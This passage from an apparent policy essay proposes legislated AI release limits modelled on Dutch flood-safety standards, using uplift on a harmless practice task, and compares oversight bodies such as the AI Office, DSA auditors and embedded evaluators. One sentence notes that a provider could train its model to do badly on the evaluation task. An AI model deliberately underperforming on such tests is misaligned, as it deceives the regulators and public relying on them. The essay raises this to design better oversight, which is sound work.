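Engineers estimate how many people a flood would kill and how strong a dike is, and they can correct these estimates without asking parliament. But they cannot change the figure of 1 in 100,000, because it reflects how much safety the country wants and is willing to pay for. Citizens who think the figure is too lax know what to object to and which politicians to vote out.

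Legislators could not copy this method directly for AI. Dutch engineers have long records of water levels and storms, but nobody can calculate the yearly chance that a model causes a pandemic. A parliament would have to limit something that experts can measure. For instance, it might forbid a model's release if untrained people complete over 5 percentage points more of the steps in a harmless practice task, similar to making a virus, with the model than with a search engine. If volunteers completed 12% of the steps with a search engine, the provider could release a model with which they completed 15%, but not one with which they completed 20%.

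The practice task used for such a limit may be a poor guide to real attacks, and a provider could train its model to do badly on the task. Experts would therefore need to be free to change it, but each change would alter what the 5 points mean in practice. Parliament would need a report on each change and the chance to revise the figure.

### How the bodies could work together

The table compares the alternatives. The last column names what each adds to a decision that the provider would otherwise make alone.

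| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it may see | What it may stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | The public | Documents and the model | The release or continued sale of a model | Independence and an indirect mandate |
| Platform auditor under the Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | Data and premises | Nothing | Expertise and some independence |
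| Verifier under SB 813 | The company, from those the state has designated | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | Nothing | Expertise and some independence |
| Private regulator in a regulatory market | The company, from those with a licence | The company | Whatever its licence and rules require | Violations of its rules | Expertise, applied to goals with a mandate |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Depends on the agreement | Work in progress, as far as the company allows | Nothing, unless the company agrees | Expertise at an early stage |
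| Legislature | Voters | The public | Published evidence and expert advice | Any release above its limit | A democratic mandate |

No body in the table scores well on all three gains, but a law could combine several bodies. A parliament could set the limit and charge every large developer a fee. The AI Office could use the money to pay evaluators and assign them to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that no company could choose a lenient one. The evaluators would work inside the companies and send their results to both the company and the Office.

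The law could also specify what happens when a result is ambiguous. Suppose the evaluators estimate that a model helps untrained people by 4 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 7. The provider would want to go ahead because the best estimate is below the limit of 5. The law could require it to wait until further tests bring the whole range below the limit, or until the Office consents within, say, ten working days and publishes its reasons. This rule would sometimes delay a safe model. Whether to accept such delays is another value judgement, which parliament could make when it set the limit.
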